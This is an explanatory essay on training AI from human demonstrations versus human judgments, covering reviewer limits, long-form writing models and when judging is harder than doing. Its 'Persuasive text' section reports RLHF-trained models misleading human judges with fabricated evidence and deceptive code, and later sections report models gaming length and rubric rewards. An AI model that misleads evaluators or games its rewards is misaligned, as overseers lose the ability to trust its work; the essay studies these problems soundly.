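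Silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment. The company didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that reversals don't measure slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. AI-written code that a person did review took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first review to approval.

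*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller change in public AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it.

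### Too little time

Reviewers who approve a long change without comment may have been short of time, tired, or impressed by tidy code. These causes lead to different errors and need different remedies.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people's judgment when they had too little time. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They were given a model's argument for one answer and the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long and would take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Ten programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

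Each group judged a model's output from before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions, one reward model learned from people who judged answers and arguments with no time limit, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, the model earned reward by passing two simple tests that imitated how the students checked code.

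| Task and reward | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even before this training, readers were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the passages contained enough information to settle the questions. Lack of time is a likely reason for the errors, but Wen and colleagues had no group with longer to read, so they could not measure its effect.

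### Persuasive text

The time limit was the same before and after training, so something else caused the increase in people's errors. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, 558 seconds compared with 540. The models had barely become more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When the question-answering model was trained with the reward from untimed judgments, people judged its answers less accurately than chance.

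Wen and colleagues found that the trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Readers were more often completely confident in a wrong answer. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, although they could fail more of the full tests than the original model's did. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, the model became more accurate and misled people much less. The problem was therefore rewarding what looked right to a person, not reinforcement learning itself.

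The experiment is strong evidence about optimising against weak judgments, but weaker evidence about comparisons, because only the Chatbot Arena reward came from people choosing between two answers, and it produced the smallest rise in errors. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

Length is a simpler surface cue. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, wrote longer but worse answers. In their work on book summaries, Wu and colleagues guarded against this by asking raters to judge how well each summary used its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters judged whether the first made better use of 100 tokens than the second did of 200. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on ratings.

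Judges are sometimes right to be influenced by appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly and look at its documents as images before submitting them. This removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and experts then preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. A client would also care about black squares in a report. But judges may give appearance too much weight, because they can see layout at a glance and may need an hour to find a wrong figure on page 12.

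### Tired raters

Average error rates like those above can't reveal fatigue, because fatigue is a decline over a working session. People comparing robot videos for *FARPLS* got tired, but raters can also improve with practice, as two of the researchers in FluidTest did. A fair test would give raters the same texts in different orders and check whether they made more errors on the texts that came late.

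For long texts, such a test would take many hours. Suppose raters matched an expert's verdict 80 per cent of the time when fresh and 75 per cent when tired. Detecting the drop with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,100 judgments early in a session and 1,100 late. At an hour each, that is 2,200 hours of work. The doubled workload in He and colleagues' study doesn't measure fatigue either, since busy reviewers may be choosing which changes to review closely.

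Fatigue would also do less harm than persuasive text if it only made people careless. Suppose a tired rater reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of answers at random. Every real preference then looks weaker by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and detecting a slight one takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many comparisons. If one answer in ten is reversed, this is 1.56. More answers can make up for random mistakes, but not for a shared tendency to believe confident arguments, which the reward model will learn as if it were a real preference. If fatigue makes people rely more on length or layout, extra answers won't correct that either.

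### Splitting texts and using rubrics

Splitting a text saves raters time, as the book study showed, but each rater then sees only part of it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. A rater at the next step would see only the summary and have no reason to object.

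Errors of this kind accumulate, and whole-book summaries scored much lower than summaries from the individual steps. Raters also agreed less when they had to work from incoherent summaries. Training on all the steps produced no better book summaries than training on the first group of passages and their combined summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. Someone still has to check the finished summary against the source for mistaken context and for themes that no single passage makes prominent.

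A rubric lists what the rater should look for. In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent that claimed to have used a tool without calling it got the lowest score, however well it wrote. The annotators' high agreement suggests that such rules can work, but the study had no comparison group without a rubric. Raters still have to find the evidence for each item and notice serious faults that the rubric leaves out. Developers now also use rubrics to train models that write long texts.

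### Summaries, critiques and model judges

A model can also summarize and assess the text before the rater judges it. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) used GPT-4o to give raters a summary of about 400 words and a short account of each response's strengths and weaknesses. This makes rating quicker, but a rater who relies on the summary is partly judging GPT-4o's interpretation of the text. The rater needs to look up the passages behind any criticism and read some of the text that the summary left out.

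Programmers often do this kind of checking. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid. The survey found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties of a growing volume of code. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested written critiques or similar aids on subtle, misleading errors, where people need them most.

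They also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. Their classifier caught almost all the programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

A model judge replaces the human rater altogether. Patwardhan and colleagues built one from GPT-5 that agreed with experts 65.7 per cent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. Random choices would score 50 to 56 per cent, so the gap is larger than it looks. Measured from that baseline, the model's agreement with experts was between two-thirds and three-quarters of the agreement between experts. It agreed with experts less when judging strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured answers like its own. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the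 model couldn't grade them reliably, such as those that needed internet access, and they still recommend expert grading.

Model judges do worse on stories. In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of long narratives, three people compared 20 pairs of stories. A model judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at about 0.41 for plot and creativity and 0.22 for development. The people agreed with one another more than with the model.

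Model judges can favour longer answers, as people do, according to *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, and the order of the two answers can also sway them. Showing each pair in both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, exposes the order effect. But the judges in that study, including models trained specifically to score behaviour, were much less accurate on long logs. Developers therefore need people to check a sample of the longest cases, which take the most time to read.

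## Training models to write at length

Long texts are slow to read and even slower to write, so demonstrations are expensive if someone has to write them to order. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid trained writers $75 for an excerpt of up to 450 words and $75 for ten judgments of which of two excerpts was better written. One demonstration cost as much as ten comparisons, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues cite about equal prices for a demonstration and a comparison of short texts. At the writers' rates, a manuscript of 100,000 words would cost $25,000.

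But a developer doesn't have to commission every example. Millions of books already exist, and one language model can write examples for another. The case for imitation depends on whether these cheaper texts work as demonstrations.

### Longer examples, longer answers

In 2024, language models could take in 100,000 tokens at once but rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced this limit to the examples used for fine-tuning. They made three training sets from 180,000 ordinary chat examples by removing those with answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. Models trained on these sets wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The second and third sets contained 98 and 99.9 per cent of the original examples, so the amount of data can hardly explain why the third model wrote twice as much as the second.

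To raise the limit, the researchers had GPT-4o plan each long answer and then write it one paragraph at a time, with the earlier paragraphs included in its input. This produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. If the examples averaged 5,000 words, commissioning them from Chakrabarty's writers would have cost about $7.5 million. After fine-tuning on these and the chat examples, two open models could write answers of 10,000 to 20,000 words. They probably didn't go further because fewer than 100 examples were longer than 20,000 words.

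Training on long examples raised one model's score for matching the requested length from 0 to 80 out of 100 on requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words. Its average quality score rose from 77 to 82, but GPT-4o assigned the quality scores and had also written the examples.

Bai and colleagues improved the model further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. To make the pairs, they sampled four answers to each long writing instruction, scored them automatically for quality and length, and matched the best with one of the others. In human comparisons, the DPO version beat the earlier one 58 per cent of the time.

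Existing human texts worked badly as demonstrations. The researchers selected 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, much of it from the web, and had a model invent an instruction for each. A model fine-tuned on these still scored 0 for length on the longest requests, and its writing was no better. Bai and colleagues attribute this to messy web pages and instructions unlike those of real users. The result suggests that an existing text is a useful demonstration only if it is good and is paired with a plausible request.

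### Imitating a single author

Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same technique with much better texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Margaret Atwood, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. Then, using behaviour cloning with each author as the demonstrator, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o per author to produce the passages from the descriptions.

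The study compared the models with 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each writer received a description of a passage, 20 samples of its author's work and an account of the author's style, and took as long as they liked to write an excerpt. In the first part of the study, ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions for 50 authors. In the second, the fine-tuned models wrote the excerpts for their 30 authors. The training data excluded the passages that the excerpts were meant to emulate.

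Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, with the original passage in view, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers judged one another's work, and 516 college-educated general readers also took part, for a total of 10,920 judgments:

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI chosen, prompted | AI chosen, fine-tuned |
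|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 57% | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI, but these ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one wins. Since one wins whenever the other loses, the result is the square of the ordinary odds:

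$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the share of judgments that favour the AI. A ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI excerpt about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The study's own estimates of $p$ after fine-tuning fit this formula, and the table's shares for prompted models are calculated from it.

Fine-tuning a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. For $81, a developer could buy about 11 comparisons by trained writers, far too few to train a reward model. These costs don't include a licence from the author or the editing needed to turn the output into a publishable book. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that building models to emulate authors in this way should not count as fair use under American copyright law. If courts agree, the total cost will depend on what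 authors charge for a licence.

The study used readers' comparisons only to evaluate the models, so it can't show how a model trained on such comparisons would have done. The prompted models are a poor substitute for one, because the fine-tuned models started from GPT-4o and so share whatever preference training it had. Fine-tuning did remove much of what made the prose recognisable as AI writing, including its clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as AI-written and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

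Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt of at most 450 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that models could not yet sustain a plot and consistent themes over thousands of words on their own. The result is good evidence that imitation can capture an author's style, but it provides little evidence about long texts.

### Reinforcement learning without long examples

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on *LongWriter*, argue the opposite in *LongWriter-Zero*. They argue that a model fine-tuned on machine-written texts can't greatly surpass the model that wrote them, and that training a model to predict one word at a time doesn't directly reward coherence across the whole text. They therefore used reinforcement learning, with no long examples to copy in that stage.

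The training used three rewards. The first was for length. If a user wanted 3,000 words, an answer of 2,700 to 3,300 words earned the full reward of 1, while one of 1,800 words earned $1{,}800/2{,}700 = 0.67$. The second came from a reward model fitted to human comparisons of writing, and the third checked the answer's format and penalised repetition. The training algorithm was GRPO, which Poutine's developers had also used for driving.

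The researchers compared this with fine-tuning on ordinary chats and *LongWriter*'s 6,000 examples. They used two starting points, a base model with 32 billion parameters and the same model after further pretraining, mostly on books. A model judge compared the answers to 100 writing requests with those of six other systems, which gave these ratings:

| Starting point | Fine-tuning on examples | Reinforcement learning |
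|---|---|---|
| Base model | 964 | 1,221 |
| After further pretraining | 971 | 1,447 |

If the ratings work like chess ratings, reinforcement learning would win about 81 per cent of comparisons from the first starting point and 94 per cent from the second. In a separate test, three human annotators also preferred the final model's answers to those of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. These results contradict the idea that a model needs long demonstrations in fine-tuning before it can write at length. They also suggest that the 6,000 examples were a poor way to use what the model had learned from books, since the extra pretraining added only 7 points with fine-tuning but 226 with reinforcement learning.

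But the successful model had imitated a lot of long human writing. Its further pretraining used 30 billion tokens, about 85 per cent of them from books, and in pretraining a model learns to predict the next piece of a text that somebody has written. Planning also mattered a great deal. The models in the table's right-hand column planned their answers before writing them. With neither a plan nor the extra pretraining, the model trained by reinforcement learning was rated 668, well below the fine-tuned one.

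The size of the advantage also depends on the test. On WritingBench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the model trained with reinforcement learning from the base model scored 8.12 and the fine-tuned model scored 8.08. The final model, with the extra pretraining, scored 8.69. Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge for the ratings and the basis for the writing reward model, so a shared bias may explain part of the larger gap in the ratings. The human annotators didn't compare the final model with the fine-tuned one.

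Wu, Bai and colleagues also found that their model had learned to exploit its rewards. It began stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", added slightly altered copies of earlier passages to reach the required length, and used needlessly sophisticated words. Literature and art was its weakest area on WritingBench. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning can beat imitation of machine-written texts, but not whether it would beat imitation of good books paired with realistic requests.

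### Models that judge their own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that judging creative writing is easier than producing it, because a judge only has to rank the stories it is given, while a writer has to search a vast number of possible ones. To test this, they had language models write several stories from the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rated the chosen stories better than single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger of two models.

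With two stories, the average gain in quality from choosing one instead of picking at random is

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality and $q$ is the probability that the judge chooses the better story. If the stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.04. It disappears if all the stories are equally good or the judge is guessing, and becomes negative if the judge tends to choose the worse one.

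Their training method turns this gain into a reward. The model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion of a rubric, such as plot or character. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion and give it half the total weight. Models trained on a fixed rubric had learned to earn high scores without writing much better stories, and changing the criteria makes that harder to learn.

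Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time, although the training used no human judgments. In automated tests against the original model, the model trained with the full method won 73.9 per cent of comparisons. A model trained by comparing pairs of stories on the whole rubric at once won 69.6 per cent, and one trained with ordinary rubric scoring, which scores each story separately, won 57.5 per cent. Most of the full method's improvement over ordinary rubric scoring therefore came from comparing stories.

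This is good evidence that comparisons can improve short fiction, but weaker evidence that judging stories is much easier than writing them. The test requires only that a model choose among its own stories better than chance. A person could pass a similar test with pairs of robot clips by noticing that the robot dropped a cup in one of them, even if they would find it easier to demonstrate the task. Motwani and colleagues also did not include an imitation baseline. Their trained model, with 4 billion parameters, won only 40 per cent of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not received this training. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the larger one's stories might have worked better or worse than their method.

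### Length, style and merit

The researchers had different goals, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A computer can count words, so a developer who wants longer texts can reward length directly, without examples. But if the goal is to write like Ishiguro, his books define it, just as records of human games define human-like chess. No collection of texts defines good writing in general. Comparisons are more promising for that goal because they aren't limited by the examples, but the result depends on which readers make them.

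General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' prose to the trained writers' work, but the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices might have reinforced writing that experts disliked. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow, clarity and emotional effect. Experts paid more attention to narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular devices served the whole piece. Fine-tuning on an author's books did not require choosing between these judges during training, and both groups preferred the result.

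The judging method matters too, because a developer could report either success or failure from the same judge depending on whether it compares stories or scores them. In direct comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred stories by the model that Motwani and colleagues had trained over the original model's 59 per cent of the time. When it scored stories against a rubric, the trained model averaged slightly less than the original, at 40.0 compared with 40.8.

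Many developers now combine imitation with training on judgments of the model's output. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) fine-tunes a model on stories, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward model based on human preferences. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains its reward model on the separate requirements in a writing instruction. *R2-Write* (2026) also starts with fine-tuning, then uses a model judge to compare each new text with a high-quality reference, which the writing model is trained to beat rather than copy.

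A fairer test of the two methods would use two copies of the same base model, one fine-tuned on good books with realistic requests and the other trained on readers' comparisons of its own long drafts. Both kinds of reader would then judge the results. Equal budgets would be hard to arrange. A single comparison of two 5,000-word stories would cost about $83 at the per-word rate Chakrabarty's trained writers earned for judging quality, slightly more than fine-tuning a model on a typical author's complete works.

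## When judging is harder than doing

Paying someone to compare two long stories costs far less than paying them to write one, but the CPR instructors couldn't see what they had to judge. The choice between demonstrations and comparisons depends partly on whether judging is generally easier than doing, as people often assume.

### Easy cases and hard ones

The assumption that checking is easier than solving owes much to computer science. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as large sudoku puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes problems no computer can solve quickly, and for those problems checking is easier than solving. But this doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check.

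For problems outside NP, doing can be easier than judging. Suppose the task is to write a program that eventually stops. The writer can choose a program they understand, such as one that prints a word and ends. But the judge has to handle any program submitted, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

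The judge could send the program back and ask for one that obviously stops. Everyday tasks often allow this too. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches high, a judge needs precise instruments only if the pile is almost exactly six inches high, and even then can ask for a higher pile instead of measuring.

The doer can also make judging easier by showing their working. A computer can easily multiply two 300-digit primes, but no one knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Given the primes, a computer can check this in a moment. Similarly, it can be hard to tell from a video whether a robot has tightened a lid properly, but a log of the forces it applied can make this easy to check.

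Sending work back is less useful for training a robot, because by then the robot has already made both attempts. Judges also have to know they can't judge a case before they can send it back, and the CPR instructors didn't realise how little they could tell about compression depth.

Training can make this worse by rewarding whatever persuades the judge, as Wen and colleagues found. A second person or a model can help by pointing out faults, since a fault is easier to confirm than to find, but confirming those faults doesn't show that there are no others.

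### One right answer or many

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of right answers also matters. If a task has only one, a judge who can do the task can work out the answer and check for a match, so judging is little harder than doing. If there are many, an answer that differs from the judge's may also be right, and the judge has to assess it on its merits.

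More right answers also make the doer's job easier. Suppose the doer guesses at random and can recognise a right answer. On average, they need

$$\text{number of guesses} = \frac{|S|}{|A|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of possible answers and $|A|$ is the number of right ones. If one answer in a million is right, this takes a million guesses, but if one in five is right, it takes five. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may still be hard to trace.

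One example from Chandak and colleagues is the task of drawing two networks with different structures. The doer can draw one with three links and one with four. The judge may receive two large networks with the same number of links, and has to establish that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Chandak and colleagues call this NP-hard. Nobody has proved that, but no known method is fast for all networks. Judging is hard when the boundary between right and wrong answers is complicated, however many right answers there are. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but anyone can recognise one from its last digit.

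There are many safe ways to drive past a cyclist, and the boundary between safe and unsafe paths is complicated. A driver needs to find only one safe path, while a rater has to assess paths they would never take themselves. FluidTest's annotators needed to see the expert's path to answer consistently, which made their job closer to matching against a known answer. Matching is easier for language models too. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters graded almost perfectly when it had the right answer to compare with (0.97 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa). A model about 400 times as large scored 0.72 without the answer.

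A judge can therefore grade an attempt by comparing it with a demonstration, but this may penalise a good attempt for being different, as Waymo's Rater Feedback Score can.

Choosing the better of two attempts is easier than deciding whether one attempt is good enough, but people and models can choose correctly for bad reasons. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to pick the true answer from two options without seeing the question, and it was right 83 per cent of the time on one benchmark of common misconceptions. Similarly, a rater who always picks the smoother of two robot clips may usually be right, but will teach the robot the wrong thing whenever the smoother attempt is worse.

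### Tasks that are easier to check

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Users can't see every fault, though, and a site that works for them may still leak their passwords.

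Wei also gives examples where checking takes as long as doing, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests does for a program.

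Wei claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what counts as good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. People can often judge robot clips in seconds, but their judgments may not track quality closely. Judging book summaries takes far too long. But Wei's claim is about training by trial and error. With enough examples, a developer can clone an author's style or a chess player's habits without being able to check any of the outputs.

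*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models check and write solutions to recent olympiad mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 step-by-step solutions, and experts found that 58 per cent of the 1,860 steps were correct. Each model then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it graded a higher share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

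This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would grade as many steps correctly as it had solved correctly. A stricter measure averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, so approving everything scores 50 per cent. Across all the solutions, GPT-5 scored 86.5 per cent on this measure, Gemini 83.4 and Claude 70.6. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were correct throughout. The strongest models could therefore find many of the errors in work of this difficulty.

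Weaker models approved almost every step. Pandit and colleagues found that models that were better at solving such problems were generally better at catching errors, and they suggest that a judge may need some skill at the task. Similarly, basketball players predicted free throws better than coaches and journalists did.

But a judge doesn't always need to be able to do the task. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, but couldn't produce a single valid route.

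In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught language models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer before they could give it. When the researchers later trained them on a different answer, the models gave the new one but often still accepted the old one too. A developer who uses a model as a judge should therefore check that it rejects answers that used to be right.

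For people, checking can be slow even when it is easier than doing. The experts spent more than 500 hours on *Hard2Verify*, including a pilot study and several rounds of review. That is at least two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini needed at most about 15 minutes to write one.

### Making judging as complex as doing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) test most directly how this gap affects training. They start by asking why fitting a reward model and then practising against it usually works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and new attempts by the policy don't add any.

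They prove that the two approaches should produce the same result under ideal conditions, including that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. They argue that the results differ in practice because the rule for judging is often simpler than the rule for doing, and networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. Training against a simple reward model then narrows the search to policies that do well by some simple standard.

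The main task was summarising online posts. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, the researchers trained one policy directly on comparisons. They also fit a reward model to the comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and trained the policy further on the best and worst of these. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people.

In a revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the researchers then tried two ways of removing the gap between judging and doing. The first was to ask for two-word summaries, which are almost as simple to write as to judge. The second was to make judging harder by scoring each summary on how many words it shared, in the same order, with a reference summary that the models never saw. A judge would need to know the reference to predict this score perfectly, and anyone who knew it could copy it out.

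| Task and measure | Direct training | With reward model and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, wins against human reference | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries, wins against reference | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Summaries scored by shared words (0 to 1) | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage of practice fell from almost 10 points to about 1 with two-word summaries, and disappeared with the shared-words score. These results fit the explanation well. But shortening the summaries also changed the task in other ways, such as leaving less room for improvement. The models also had only 1.4 billion parameters.

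Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as judges, and argued that a policy has the harder job because it must also learn to write. Razin and colleagues dispute this explanation because their network model learned to judge without learning to produce anything. They attribute the difference to policies relying on the particular words in an answer.

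Both methods in the experiment learned from comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test learning from demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues think the same argument applies to imitation, where inverse reinforcement learning would beat behavioral cloning if the reward is simpler than the policy. They also expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, including robotics, but haven't tested this.

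A rule that is simple for a network may also be hard for a person to apply. For example, people watching a video of CPR had trouble judging whether the compressions reached the required depth.

### What a judgment costs

An unreliable answer carries much less than one bit of information. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person is right with probability $q$, a comparison carries at most $1-H(q)$ bits, where

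$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Each answer provides 0.19 bits of information if the person is right 75 per cent of the time and 0.03 bits if they are right 60 per cent of the time. Matching the information in one perfect answer would take at least 5 answers at 75 per cent accuracy, or 34 at 60 per cent.

To see what this means for cost, take a robot arm that puts a cup on a shelf, and assume the following:

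- Everyone earns $20 an hour.
- An attempt takes 30 seconds and the reset another 30, with one person supervising.
- One attempt in a hundred breaks a $10 cup.
- Each comparison uses two new attempts. A second person watches both clips at normal speed and takes 5 seconds to answer.
- A demonstration lasts 30 seconds but takes 90 seconds of an operator's time, the same ratio as in the original ALOHA sessions, and breaks nothing.

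The text task is to write a professional document like those in Patwardhan and colleagues' study, where doing a task cost $361 and judging one cost $86. We assume that comparing two model-written drafts also costs $86 and that generating each draft costs $1.

| | Cup on a shelf | Professional document |
|---|---|---|
| Two new attempts | $0.87 | $2 |
| Judging them | $0.36 | $86 |
| Total per comparison | $1.23 | $88 |
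| Cost per bit, answers 75% right | $6.50 | $466 |
| Cost per bit, answers 60% right | $42 | $3,030 |
| One demonstration | $0.50 | $361 |

A comparison costs about two and a half times as much as a demonstration for the robot, but only a quarter as much for the document. The robot's attempts make up most of the cost of its comparisons, so saving the rater a few seconds would matter less than improving their accuracy. Letting the rater watch both clips twice would add 33 cents, which would be worth it if their accuracy rose from 60 to just over 61 per cent.

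The costs per bit are minimums, because a comparison carries less information if the reward model can already predict the answer. They also can't show how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, because the number of bits in a demonstration depends on how precisely the computer records it. Recording every joint angle twice as precisely adds a bit to each number but may not teach the robot anything more.

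The bits in a comparison are about what the person wants. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without going through a wall is better than anything else, from which an algorithm can work out a route from any square. A cloned policy has to learn which way to turn at every square it might reach. A few bits about the goal can therefore be more useful than many bits about one route, if the algorithm can practice easily.

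Only experiments can show how many comparisons replace a demonstration. In the simulations with artificial users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, one demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons. At the robot prices above, those comparisons would cost $12 to $31, while the demonstration would cost 50 cents. If the clips already existed, the comparisons would still cost $3.60 to $9. In OpenAI's work on book passages, 5,000 comparisons were about as useful as 5,000 extra demonstrations. If that were also true of professional documents, an $88 comparison would be about as useful as a $361 demonstration. Both ratios come from other tasks, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that demonstrations are much cheaper for the same benefit in the robot case, and comparisons are much cheaper in the document case.

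### Four questions about each case

Demonstrations can be the better choice because judging is hard or because demonstrations are cheap. One way to tell which reason applies is to ask what would change if demonstrations cost a hundred times as much. A company that clones ordinary driving would have good reason to rely more on human judgments or on rewards in simulation. But a developer who wants simulated traffic with the right share of drivers who brake late would still need recordings, because judgments of single clips don't show what that share is.

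Some cases don't fit neatly into either group. People may have judged the simulated pen by a sensible standard of their own, and rare crashes are a problem for both methods.

The table sorts the main cases by which explanation fits best. The last group contains tasks where comparisons have the advantage.

| Case | Is a competent demonstrator available? | Can the judge see what matters? | How long does a judgment take? | What does a rollout risk? |
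|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging is harder* | | | | |
| Skills that depend on pressure | Yes, but the recording must include force | Often not: 32% correct on CPR depth | About the length of the clip | Damage to objects, or injury |
| Human-like chess and traffic | Yes, in existing records | Not how often each behaviour occurs | Seconds per clip, but thousands of moves to measure a blunder rate | Nothing in a game or simulation |
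| *Unclear* | | | | |
| Simulated pen | Yes | Disputed: 55–60% of answers contradicted the reward | Probably seconds | Nothing |
| *Demonstrating is cheap* | | | | |
| Robot arm with a good teleoperation rig | Yes, after brief practice | Usually | 16–28 seconds to watch two ALOHA attempts | Broken objects |
| Ordinary driving | Yes, millions of drivers | Usually, with training: FluidTest's researchers agreed on 79% of scenes | 5–7 seconds for a drawn path, 4 minutes for a ride | Injury or death |
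| Minecraft tasks | Yes | Yes: judges ranked the experts first | About 5 minutes | Nothing |
| One author's style | Yes, in published books | Yes, for short excerpts | Minutes at most for an excerpt, far longer for a book | Computing time |
| *Comparisons have the advantage* | | | | |
| Simulated backflip on one leg | No | Yes | 3–5 seconds | Nothing |
| Summaries of book passages | Yes, at 4 minutes each plus reading | Yes | 1.5 minutes plus reading | Computing time |
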